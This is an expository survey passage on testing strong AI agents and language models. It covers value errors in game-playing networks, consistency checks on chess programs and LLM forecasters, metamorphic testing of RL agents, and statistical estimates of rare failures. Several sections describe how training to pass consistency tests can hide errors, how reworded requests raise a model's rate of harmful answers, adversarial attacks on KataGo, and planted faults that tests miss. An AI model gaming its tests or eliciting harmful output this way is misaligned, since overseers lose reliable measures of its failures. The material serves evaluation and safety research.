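| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the counts are odd. The winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, because reducing it from 9 to 2 (0010 in binary) makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are all even.

Zhou and Riis trained small AlphaZero-style agents on Nim. In one position, the agent's policy gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which loses. The value network correctly rated the resulting position as bad, but the search didn't find the winning move after more than four million simulations. By the published figures, it had used only about nine of them on the winning move, because the policy gave that move such a low probability.

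With five heaps, the value network correctly identified the winner in about 90% of positions. Its accuracy fell to just above 60% with six heaps and to close to 50%, the same as guessing, with seven. The rule that determines the winner depends on whether a number is odd or even. Changing a single digit reverses the answer, so a network that ignores even one digit has learned nothing useful. In Go or chess, by contrast, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

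Zhou and Riis ran two experiments to test whether parity was responsible. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that store each position separately. The policy became about twice as accurate on five heaps, but the value estimates hardly improved. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. The best strategy in that game is to take one counter at a time, and the networks learned it within ten rounds of training. The second experiment is weaker evidence, because the new game is much easier in every respect.

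Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't try every network design or training setting. Their results suggest that some kinds of rules are hard for these agents to learn, but not that a larger agent would fail at Nim or that parity explains KataGo's errors.

### Measuring the link between rarity and error

Leela's errors are indirect evidence that networks learn rare positions badly, because nobody counted how often each position came up in training. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* reports such a count for ordinary tic-tac-toe, where a computer can check every legal position. A small AlphaZero agent got optimal results against a perfect opponent, yet its value estimates were often wrong, especially in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. These errors did not show in its play because it also used search to choose moves.

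Another agent started its training games from random positions, so it visited every position many times. It made essentially no large errors in its value estimates. This is better evidence that a lack of visits causes the errors, because the researchers changed how often the agent visited positions and the large errors essentially disappeared. Go has far too many positions for this remedy.

Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four. In their agents' games, the nth most common position occurred with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. If α = 1, the 10,000th most common position occurs 10,000 times less often than the most common one. Compared with a solver's results, the agents' value estimates tended to be less accurate for rarer positions, even though these are usually easier to solve. Most rare positions occur late in the game, when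 few moves remain. Larger networks had smaller errors.

In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, however, agents with larger networks played better only up to a point, and then worse. Many different games of checkers or Oware lead to the same late positions, so these positions are unusually common in training. Neumann and Gros found that the largest agents evaluated these common positions better but did worse on the early positions that matter more.

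### How far the results carry over

An error rate from an endgame table weights every position equally, so it doesn't measure how often an adversary could make the program err. The 423 errors in the pawn endgame would matter far more if an opponent could reliably bring one about. Haque and colleagues didn't test this, but the table would make it possible, since it identifies the errors and a computer could search backward from them for positions that lead there by force.

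The tic-tac-toe researchers began studying this question in Connect Four by making an agent play 100,000 games against itself and always choose the move it rated worst. These games reached 52,768 different late positions that its value function badly misjudged. On the scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, its estimates were typically off by about 1.5. But the researchers controlled both sides, and an opponent who chose only half the moves might not reach these positions. The search might also have corrected the agent's move in many of them.

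Solved positions can be much easier than the rest of the game. With four chess pieces on the board, for example, there are few moves to search. Solved positions can also be more unusual, like the Go problems, which were composed to illustrate a mathematical theory. KataGo's 73.6% on these problems therefore can't be used to estimate how often it errs in ordinary play.

High accuracy on solved positions doesn't rule out serious weaknesses elsewhere. KataGo could play all the solved Go endgames perfectly and still lose to the cyclic attack. The solver works only when safe stones separate the contested areas, whereas the attack depends on a large group that appears safe but isn't.

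## Consistency tests where no correct answer is known

In the middle of a chess game, there is no exact solution to check a program's rating of a position against. But anyone who knows the rules can check that two positions are equivalent, and a program that rates one as winning and the other as even must be wrong about at least one of them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this observation into a method for testing superhuman programs.

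### What a contradiction proves

The method needs a relation P between inputs that people can check, and a relation Q that must then hold between the true answers, even if nobody knows what those answers are. A program f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If P holds for some inputs but Q fails for the program's outputs, at least one output is wrong.

In one chess position, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and a pawn on a2, Black has a king on g8, a bishop on c8 and a pawn on a7, and White is to move. Swapping the colours and flipping the board from top to bottom gives the mirror image, in which Black has the rook, on e8, White has the bishop, on c1, and Black is to move. Here P means that x₂ is the mirror image of x₁, which a beginner can check piece by piece. Q means that the two positions have the same value for the player to move.

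Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win). Suppose it rates the original at 0.7 and the mirror image at 0.1. Whatever the true value y is,

|0.7 − y| + |0.1 − y| ≥ 0.6,

so at least one rating is off by 0.3 or more. If the player to move can force a win, y is 1 and the rating of 0.1 is the worse one. If the position is a draw, y is 0 and the rating of 0.7 is worse. The test can't tell these cases apart.

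Lan and colleagues also compared equivalent positions by adding meaningless stones to Go boards. They needed a stronger program to confirm that the positions were equivalent, whereas the rules of chess guarantee this for a mirrored position.

### Chess programs on equivalent positions

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with 400 simulations per position, enough for superhuman play. They used four rules:

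- Mirroring a position must not change its value for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. The rating should only change its sign, because the opponent is now to move.
- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- Playing the move that Leela itself recommends should leave the value about the same, again with the opposite sign.

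The rotation and reflection tests used random positions with eight pieces and recorded the largest difference in rating among seven transformed boards. The other tests used middlegame positions from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
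|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. The rates for different rules aren't directly comparable, because the pawnless positions are artificial and each had seven chances to fail.

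A program may choose the right move even when it misjudges its position. The recommended-move rule comes closest to testing the choice of move. Unlike the other rules, it can be broken even when both ratings are right, because the recommended move may be a blunder. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the rook move it recommended, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to checkmate.

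More search made Leela more consistent. Without search, 3.2% of its ratings changed by more than 0.5 after the recommended move, compared with 0.03% at 400 simulations. The gains then slowed. An eightfold increase to 3,200 simulations reduced the number of changes above 0.05 by a factor of only 3, and those above 0.25 by a factor of only 6.6. With 1,600 or more simulations, no rating in this sample changed by more than 0.75.

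Random sampling is inefficient at finding such rare errors, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and measured how much Leela's rating changed when the board was turned upside down. It then kept the positions with the largest changes, exchanged pieces between them, altered them slightly and repeated this for up to 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 simulations, the first run found up to nine times as many large violations in 50,000 positions as random sampling did. Across three runs, the rating changed by more than 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% of random positions. Some of these positions may be variants of one another, so the count could overstate the number of separate weaknesses.

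Stockfish also broke all four rules when it searched enough to match Leela's playing strength. A version with a hand-written evaluation was more consistent than the usual version with a neural network. Its ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2% of mirrored positions, compared with 0.9% for the network. But the hand-written version had to search many more positions to play equally well, and it was no more consistent when both searched the same number. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao et al., 2025) cites later work in which Stockfish became much more consistent with deeper search, and the contradictions in each position vanished beyond a certain depth.

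### Language models as forecasters, judges and chess players

Nobody can check a forecast until the date arrives, but forecasts must still obey the rules of probability. Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, for the chance that it wouldn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and in 10.9% for GPT-4. The models also sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse in successive years, which is impossible.

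For legal decisions, the researchers used the rule that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect get bail. GPT-3.5-turbo broke this rule for 78 of 1,560 suspects, denying them bail but granting it when the researchers made their records worse.

Hu and colleagues used the chess consistency rules to test six language models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received each position as a line of text and rated it in hundredths of a pawn. When the researchers rotated pawnless positions by 180 degrees, each model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. In 1,324 answers, the models called a rotated position illegal or impossible, and 818 of those answers mentioned an extra king that wasn't on the board. Many of the contradictions therefore came from misreading the text rather than misjudging the position.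 A consistency test doesn't separate these two causes unless the program explains its answer, as these models did.

When rotation is excluded, the models ranked the same by consistency as by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places. Six models are a small sample, but this is some evidence that more consistent models are also more accurate. Five of the six answered without a reasoning step, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length.

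### Making the agent's task easier

Consistency tests are a form of metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that calculates factorials. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 20 can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20.

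Such rules are harder to find for an agent that acts over many steps. Researchers have tested driving systems with rules such as "slow down by 25% if it rains", but whoever writes such a rule has to know how the right action changes. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* by comparing how whole episodes end. They make the agent's task slightly easier, for instance by removing a car from the road ahead. If the agent got through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable, because the driving decisions it made in the heavier traffic would have worked again.

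The argument also covers tasks with an element of chance. Let F(s) be the probability that the agent fails from state s, and F*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If t is an easier version of s, then F*(t) ≤ F*(s). When the agent fails more often from t than from s,

F(t) > F(s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t),

so some other policy would fail less often from t. This tells the tester more than two clashing chess ratings do, because it identifies the state that the agent handles badly: the easier one.

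Eniser and colleagues tested agents in three simulations: a car on a two-lane highway, a spacecraft landing on the moon and a two-legged walking robot. To make the tasks easier, they removed cars, lowered the ground or smoothed the terrain. The basic procedure works as follows:

1. The computer reaches new states by random actions and keeps those that differ enough from the ones it already has.
2. It runs the agent from each state.
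3. If the agent fails, it creates up to 500 slightly harder versions of the state and runs the agent on those.
4. If the agent succeeds on any of them, it reports the original state as a bug.

The changes have to be small, since an agent that fails a task will rarely succeed at a much harder one.

Counting every crash as a bug would include crashes that no agent could have avoided. In the landing task, at least half of the agent's failures in the test states were unavoidable. The highway task is small enough to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable. This calculation found an average of 589 bugs per test run, and the comparison with harder versions found 553.

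That comparison used failure rates estimated from 50 runs per state. With up to 500 harder versions to try, the agent may fail less often on one of them by chance, so some of the 553 could be false alarms. Replaying the same traffic on both roads removes this problem, and this method found 71 of 80 bugs. But it can also count a crash as a bug when the agent could have avoided it only by knowing the traffic in advance.

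### Bugs in planning

The highway and moon tests rely on a broad definition of a bug as a state from which another policy would do better. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues introduced it in *Debugging a Policy* for planning problems, in which an agent must reach a goal through a series of actions, preferably an efficient one. Under this definition, an agent can choose correctly in a bug state and go wrong only later.

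They use an example to show why a narrower definition, based on single actions, would miss some failures. An agent is in one of two connected rooms, each with its own exit, and only has to get out, however long it takes. From either room, walking to the other can be part of a successful plan, because the agent can leave from there. An agent that always walks to the other room never gets out, although each of its actions could belong to an optimal policy. If the agent were penalized for delay, the detour itself would count as an error.

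Confirming a bug is hard because it generally requires finding a better plan. Suppose the agent's plan costs 12. If a planning program finds one that costs 9, the agent's plan costs at least 3 more than necessary. If the program can prove only that no plan costs less than 7, the agent may have done nothing wrong, since the cheapest plan might cost 12. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that comparing two states doesn't solve this problem if only such upper and lower limits on each state's cost are known. The method of Eniser and colleagues also uses the fact that one state is at least as easy as the other.

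In their experiments, someone had to write the easier versions by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to derive them automatically for planning problems, where a formal model describes what every action does. The method needs information from that model, so it doesn't work with a simulator that lacks one.

### Tools and reusable tests

The testing tool Gimitest can check whether an agent that succeeds at a task also succeeds at an easier version. Gross and colleagues used it on an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, making the task easier by reducing the pole's initial tilt. They found over 100 cases in which the agent kept a more tilted pole upright but dropped a less tilted one.

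These cases depend on the assumption that a pole with less tilt is always easier to balance. If the pole is already swinging to the right, a slight tilt to the left may help the agent, and setting the pole upright would then make the task harder. When an assumption like this is false, a reasonable failure is mistaken for a bug.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that a test is fair in another way, by requiring at least one of several trained policies to pass it. A test's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, so a test that 12 of 15 policies fail has a difficulty of 0.8. If all 15 fail, the test gets a score of zero and is discarded because it may be unsolvable.

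They tried this on small versions of four Atari games, where a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. Other policies could solve about 40% to 90% of the situations that one policy had failed, depending on the game and the search method. The researchers then gave the selected tests to 20 other strong policies, which failed 5 to 23 percentage points more often than on tests selected with a single policy. In Space Invaders, about 88% of the other policies also failed situations chosen because one policy had failed them, so separately trained policies shared many weaknesses.

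This method has the same problem as a stronger program that shares the agent's blind spot. If every policy in the group makes the same avoidable error, the method discards the test that would have revealed it.

A high bug count can also be misleading, because hundreds of the bugs may be the same mistake in slightly different situations. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) therefore search for failures that differ in how the agent behaves.

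Tappler and colleagues use the simulator to find out which of two inconsistent choices is better. Their program extracts simple rules from an agent's behaviour in Pac-Man, such as going north when there is food to the north, a ghost to the west and no wall in the way. It then rotates or reflects the situation and forces the agent to make the corresponding move. If the score rises, the agent has learned the right response in one direction but not in the others. The researchers found such weaknesses in all eleven environments they tested, six versions of Pac-Man and five driving tasks.

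### Errors that leave no contradiction

A perfect agent would pass these consistency tests, but a bad agent can pass them too. A chess program that rated every position at exactly zero would satisfy all four of the rules that Leela broke, and an agent that crashes in both light and heavy traffic passes the test that compares a task with an easier version of it.

Strong programs can also be consistently wrong. Comparing a program's estimates of its chances of winning from one move to the next would have revealed little just after AlphaGo's mistake against Lee Sedol, or during most of a cyclic attack on KataGo, because the estimates stayed high.

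Suppose that, in a game that must end, a program rates all finished games correctly, and its rating of every other position equals the value of the best move according to its own ratings. Then all its ratings are correct, which can be shown by working backwards from the end. A program with a wrong rating must therefore break one of these conditions somewhere, but that may happen dozens of moves later, in a line of play that nobody has examined.

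A well-chosen rule can reveal a blind spot much earlier. Wang and colleagues in effect ran a consistency test when they opened a ring of stones without changing the fate of any group, and many versions of KataGo's network failed it. However, they knew which stones to change only because an adversary had already found the weakness. Rotating the whole board would probably not have revealed it, since a closed ring stays closed.

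Good consistency rules are harder to find outside games. Two wordings of a forecasting question may differ slightly in meaning, so Fluri and colleagues had to check their paraphrases by hand. For language-model agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses the rule that two descriptions of the same task should lead to the same final state, such as the same meeting in a calendar. This works because the task has a definite result. Two wordings of the same request for a research plan could reasonably produce different plans, and matching plans could both be bad.

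Another problem is that training an agent to pass the tests can hide its errors without reducing them. Suppose developers change a chess program so that it rates each position and its mirror image and reports the average. In the example at the start of this section, the ratings of 0.7 and 0.1 both become 0.4. If the position is a draw, the errors go from 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.4. If it is a win, they go from 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.6. In both cases the average error is unchanged, but the test no longer detects it because the two ratings now agree.

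Fluri and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and large violations of this rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But contradictions between answers to paraphrased questions rose slightly, from 12.5% to 17.3%. The instruction improved results on one test without making the forecasts more coherent in general.

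Training on failures can still fix real errors. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) started some training episodes from states that the test with easier tasks had identified as bugs. Compared with ordinary training, this clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six environments, the moon landing and the highway. The improvement was mild in two others, and results were mixed in the last two. The agents usually earned similar rewards on ordinary episodes.

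The researchers generated the test states before training began and apparently used the same states to find bugs, train the agent and count the bugs that remained. The agent could have learned to handle those states and still fail in similar ones, and the researchers warn of this kind of overfitting when a task has few bugs. Counting bugs in states that the agent never trained on would show how much of the improvement carries over.

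## Statistical estimates of rare failures

To estimate how often an agent will fail in use, a tester can draw situations at random from those the agent will meet, run the agent in each one and count the failures. A count of bugs found in states the tester chose doesn't give this rate. Nobody has to know the right action, as long as a failure is as easy to recognise as a crash. But if failures are very rare, the test takes an enormous number of trials.

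### How many trials a claim of safety needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. Then N trials contain no failure with probability (1 − p)^N. After N trials without a failure, the tester can rule out every p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

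To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester needs 3 million trials without a failure. One million is not enough, because an agent with exactly this failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing them all without failing. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Measuring a rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million trials.

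*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. It concludes that the company must test the car for at least 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, the company needs 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million miles. If the company then retrains the driving policy, it strictly has to start the count again, because the earlier miles tested a different agent.

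### Testing the hard cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials. The tester runs difficult situations more often than they occur in ordinary use and gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ)·cᵢ, with w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

Here P(x) is the probability of situation x in ordinary use, and Q(x) is its probability in the test. The number cᵢ is 1 if the agent fails in trial i and 0 otherwise.

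Suppose 1% of a car's trips are on icy roads, and the car crashes on 1 in 1,000 of these trips and on no others. Its overall crash rate is 1 in 100,000, so a test of 10,000 random trips has a 90% chance of recording no crashes. If the tester makes half of the trips icy instead, about 5 of the 5,000 icy trips will end in a crash. To correct for the extra icy trips, the tester gives each crash a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. With 5 crashes, the estimate is 5 × 0.02/10,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

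The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives every situation in which the agent can fail some chance of appearing in the test. A poor choice of Q makes individual estimates vary widely.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind applied this method to agents in two simulations. In the first, the agent drives a racing car on a track whose shape changes each episode, and it fails if it hits a wall. In the second, the agent controls a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom, and it fails if it falls over. The humanoid's starting pose changes each episode.

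To test hard cases more often, the researchers first had to identify them. The trained humanoid agent failed only about once in 110,000 episodes, so it provided almost no examples of failure. Earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often, and the researchers already had the records from training. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

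They used the predictor in two ways:

- To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest f, and repeats this until the agent fails.
- To estimate the failure rate, the program draws random starting conditions and keeps each with probability √f(x). It runs the agent on those it keeps and reweights the failures.

The square root of f is the best choice when f is accurate and chance affects whether the agent fails. A start with a 1% chance of failure is then a tenth as likely to pass the selection as a start from which the agent always fails. With f itself, it would be a hundredth as likely.

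The table gives the number of episodes each method needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Estimation counted as successful if 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate. The reduction in testing is smaller for estimating the rate than for finding a failure, because a single weak spot can produce a failure, while a good estimate has to cover all of them. Finding a failure of the humanoid agent took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

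Random testing could easily have missed these failures. The humanoid agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a random test needs more than that to have a 95% chance of producing at least one fall. A tester who stopped after 30,000 episodes would have had about a 76% chance of seeing no falls.

An alternative that needed fewer resources was to rerun the agent from starts where it had failed during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid task. It found no failures for one of the five agents, which can happen when an agent learns to handle those starts but still fails from others.

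The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In the random tests, 36 of them never failed, so the tester could only have chosen among those at random. The version chosen with the predictor's help failed less than a third as often as a random choice from the 36. Later versions weren't always more reliable, so choosing the last one would not have solved the problem.

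In a separate reference test, two of the 50 versions had no failures in 160,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues assigned them a failure rate of 1 in 160,000 and called this conservative. But by the 3/N rule, that result only rules out rates above about 1 in 53,000.

### When the weaker agents fail in different places

The predictor f has to identify the cases in which the agent is likely to fail, so the final agent must fail in situations similar to those in which its weaker versions failed. The predicted failure rate doesn't have to be accurate. If f is too high by the same factor everywhere, the test uses the same mix of cases and the estimate doesn't change.

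Suppose the weaker versions of the car skidded on ice, while the final version handles ice perfectly and crashes on 1 in 20,000 ordinary trips. A test of 10,000 trips, half of them icy, then has a 78% chance of recording no crash. The chance would be 61% with random trips, so the predictor has made the test worse. If one crash occurs, its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and the estimate is four times the true rate. The average over many tests would be correct, but a company that ran one test would most likely get an estimate of zero.

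Uesato and colleagues mention several safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, which keeps more cases in the test. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike those in its training data. A tester can also run random trials alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of trials and makes the combined test nearly as good as random testing. The random and guided trials can still both miss the same failure.

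Weaker versions of an agent can be a poor guide to how stronger versions fail. A very early version of KataGo resists the cyclic attack better than later ones do, so a predictor trained on the early version's losses would probably have given little weight to large rings of stones.

### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

A road accident usually depends on what several drivers do over many seconds, so choosing the starting conditions isn't enough. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues trained the vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and to behave like normal traffic otherwise, then reweighted the results. They trained these vehicles only on the critical moments, because most driving is uneventful and has no information about how to cause accidents. They tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it,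 and reported that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic.

The weights depend on an estimate of how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) points out that critical events on real roads are rare and expensive to record. The estimate is therefore likely to be least certain for the most dangerous manoeuvres, which affect the result most.

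### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

Language models usually generate their answers partly at random, so a model that normally refuses a harmful request may occasionally comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next piece of text, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

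In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces an unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more requests than a test contains. In their data, each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by roughly the same factor.

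For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about −2.67 for 10,000 requests and −1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

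Researchers generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

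Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate from the model's probabilities. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and counted those that contained a certain keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, a keyword is a crude sign of useful instructions, since an answer that mentions a chemical only to warn against it would also count.

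Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to measure the probability of any harmful answer to a given request. They change the model's internal activity in a direction associated with unsafe answers, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

This method applies importance sampling to answers instead of road trips. It gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

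### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied even smaller probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave random inputs to three small language models and estimated how often a particular token, such as a word or part of a word, would be the model's top choice. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once in ordinary sampling. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type.

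Two of their methods use importance sampling, with gradients to find inputs that favour the target token. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity and never need to find such an input. The better of these works as follows:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record its activity just before the output.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other.
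3. Combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
4. Count how many of these would make the model choose the target token.

The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates for the largest of the three models were wrong, calculated from the mean squared error of the logarithms.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | factor of 14 |
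| Extrapolation from a normal distribution | factor of 12 |
| Recombining two parts of the activity | factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, one token at a time | factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | factor of 5 |

These errors are probably lower than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer estimating an unknown risk may have no such tokens.

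Importance sampling did best here, but it fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular code would take too much computation to be possible, but treating the codes as random makes the probability of that code easy to estimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because two parts of a model's activity can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper's method instead breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance can be the product of nine steps that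 each have a one-in-ten chance.

Two other methods from 2026 estimate how often a model produces a rare output by chance from a fixed input. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, then reweight the copy's outputs to correct for the retraining. For outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

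The retrained copy may produce only some of the failing outputs. The samples then look consistent even though the estimate leaves out the other failures. Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights can't be used to prove that the copy covers failure paths nobody has observed. The same problem arises when a failure predictor learns from agents that fail in different places.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate, without a second model, how often rare failures occur. While the model is writing many answers at once, a program pauses it and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. The program copies answers in the rare groups, drops some in the common ones, and divides each group's total weight among those that remain. For example, if it replaces an unfinished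 answer that has a weight of 0.001 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor, and the same samples can be reused if the definition of a failure changes.

### When the situations change

Each of these estimates holds only for the situations, or the request, that the tester assumed. Let F(x) be the probability that the agent fails in situation x, and suppose that a new use makes no situation more than M times as common as it was in the old one. Then

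p_new = Σ P_new(x)·F(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x)·F(x) = M·p.

If 3 million trials without a failure have shown that p is below one in a million, and M is 100, the new failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But M may be very large if an adversary chooses the situations, as in the cyclic attack on KataGo. Similarly, a planted fault that no efficient test can find may almost never occur by chance, even though the person who planted it can trigger it at will.

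Small changes to a request can matter even without an adversary. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Drawing 10,000 ordinary samples could not confirm the lower figure, because finding no harmful answers among them would only show that the probability is below 3 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling can easily confirm a probability of 19%, and it quickly produced harmful answers for the rewordings with the highest estimates.

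Jones and colleagues assume that requests in the test and in later use come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. The inequality above still applies, but M is very large because each real situation makes up only a tiny share of the test, so the estimated failure rate has to be extremely small to be reassuring.

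### Failures that nobody recognises

A simulator can detect that a car has hit a wall, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judge. Angell and colleagues used other language models as judges. They warn that these judges make mistakes and could miss harm caused by a sufficiently capable misaligned system.

If the judge recognises only a share s of all failures, then N trials without a recognised failure give the bound

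p ≤ 3/(s·N).

In the study of altered Go boards, amateurs could confirm 70% of the errors made by programs with search. If s is the share of failures that a judge recognises, then s = 0.7 raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 3/N to 4.3/N after N trials with no recognised failures. But if the judge recognises 1% of failures, 3 million such trials show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In an unverifiable state, s is zero, and no number of trials gives a bound. Usually nobody knows s, because measuring it would require a better judge.

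False alarms make failures seem more common than they are. If a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1 of every 10,000 harmless answers, and the true failure rate is one in a million, there will be about 100 false reports for every true one.

Researchers therefore tend to test their estimation methods on events that a computer can recognise with certainty. Yang and colleagues mainly used the appearance of a particular token. They could calculate its true probability precisely, because the model assigns that token a probability at every step, even when it chooses another. A computer can also recognise every wrong move in a solved chess endgame, but nobody has defined a subtly bad research plan precisely enough for a computer to recognise one with certainty.

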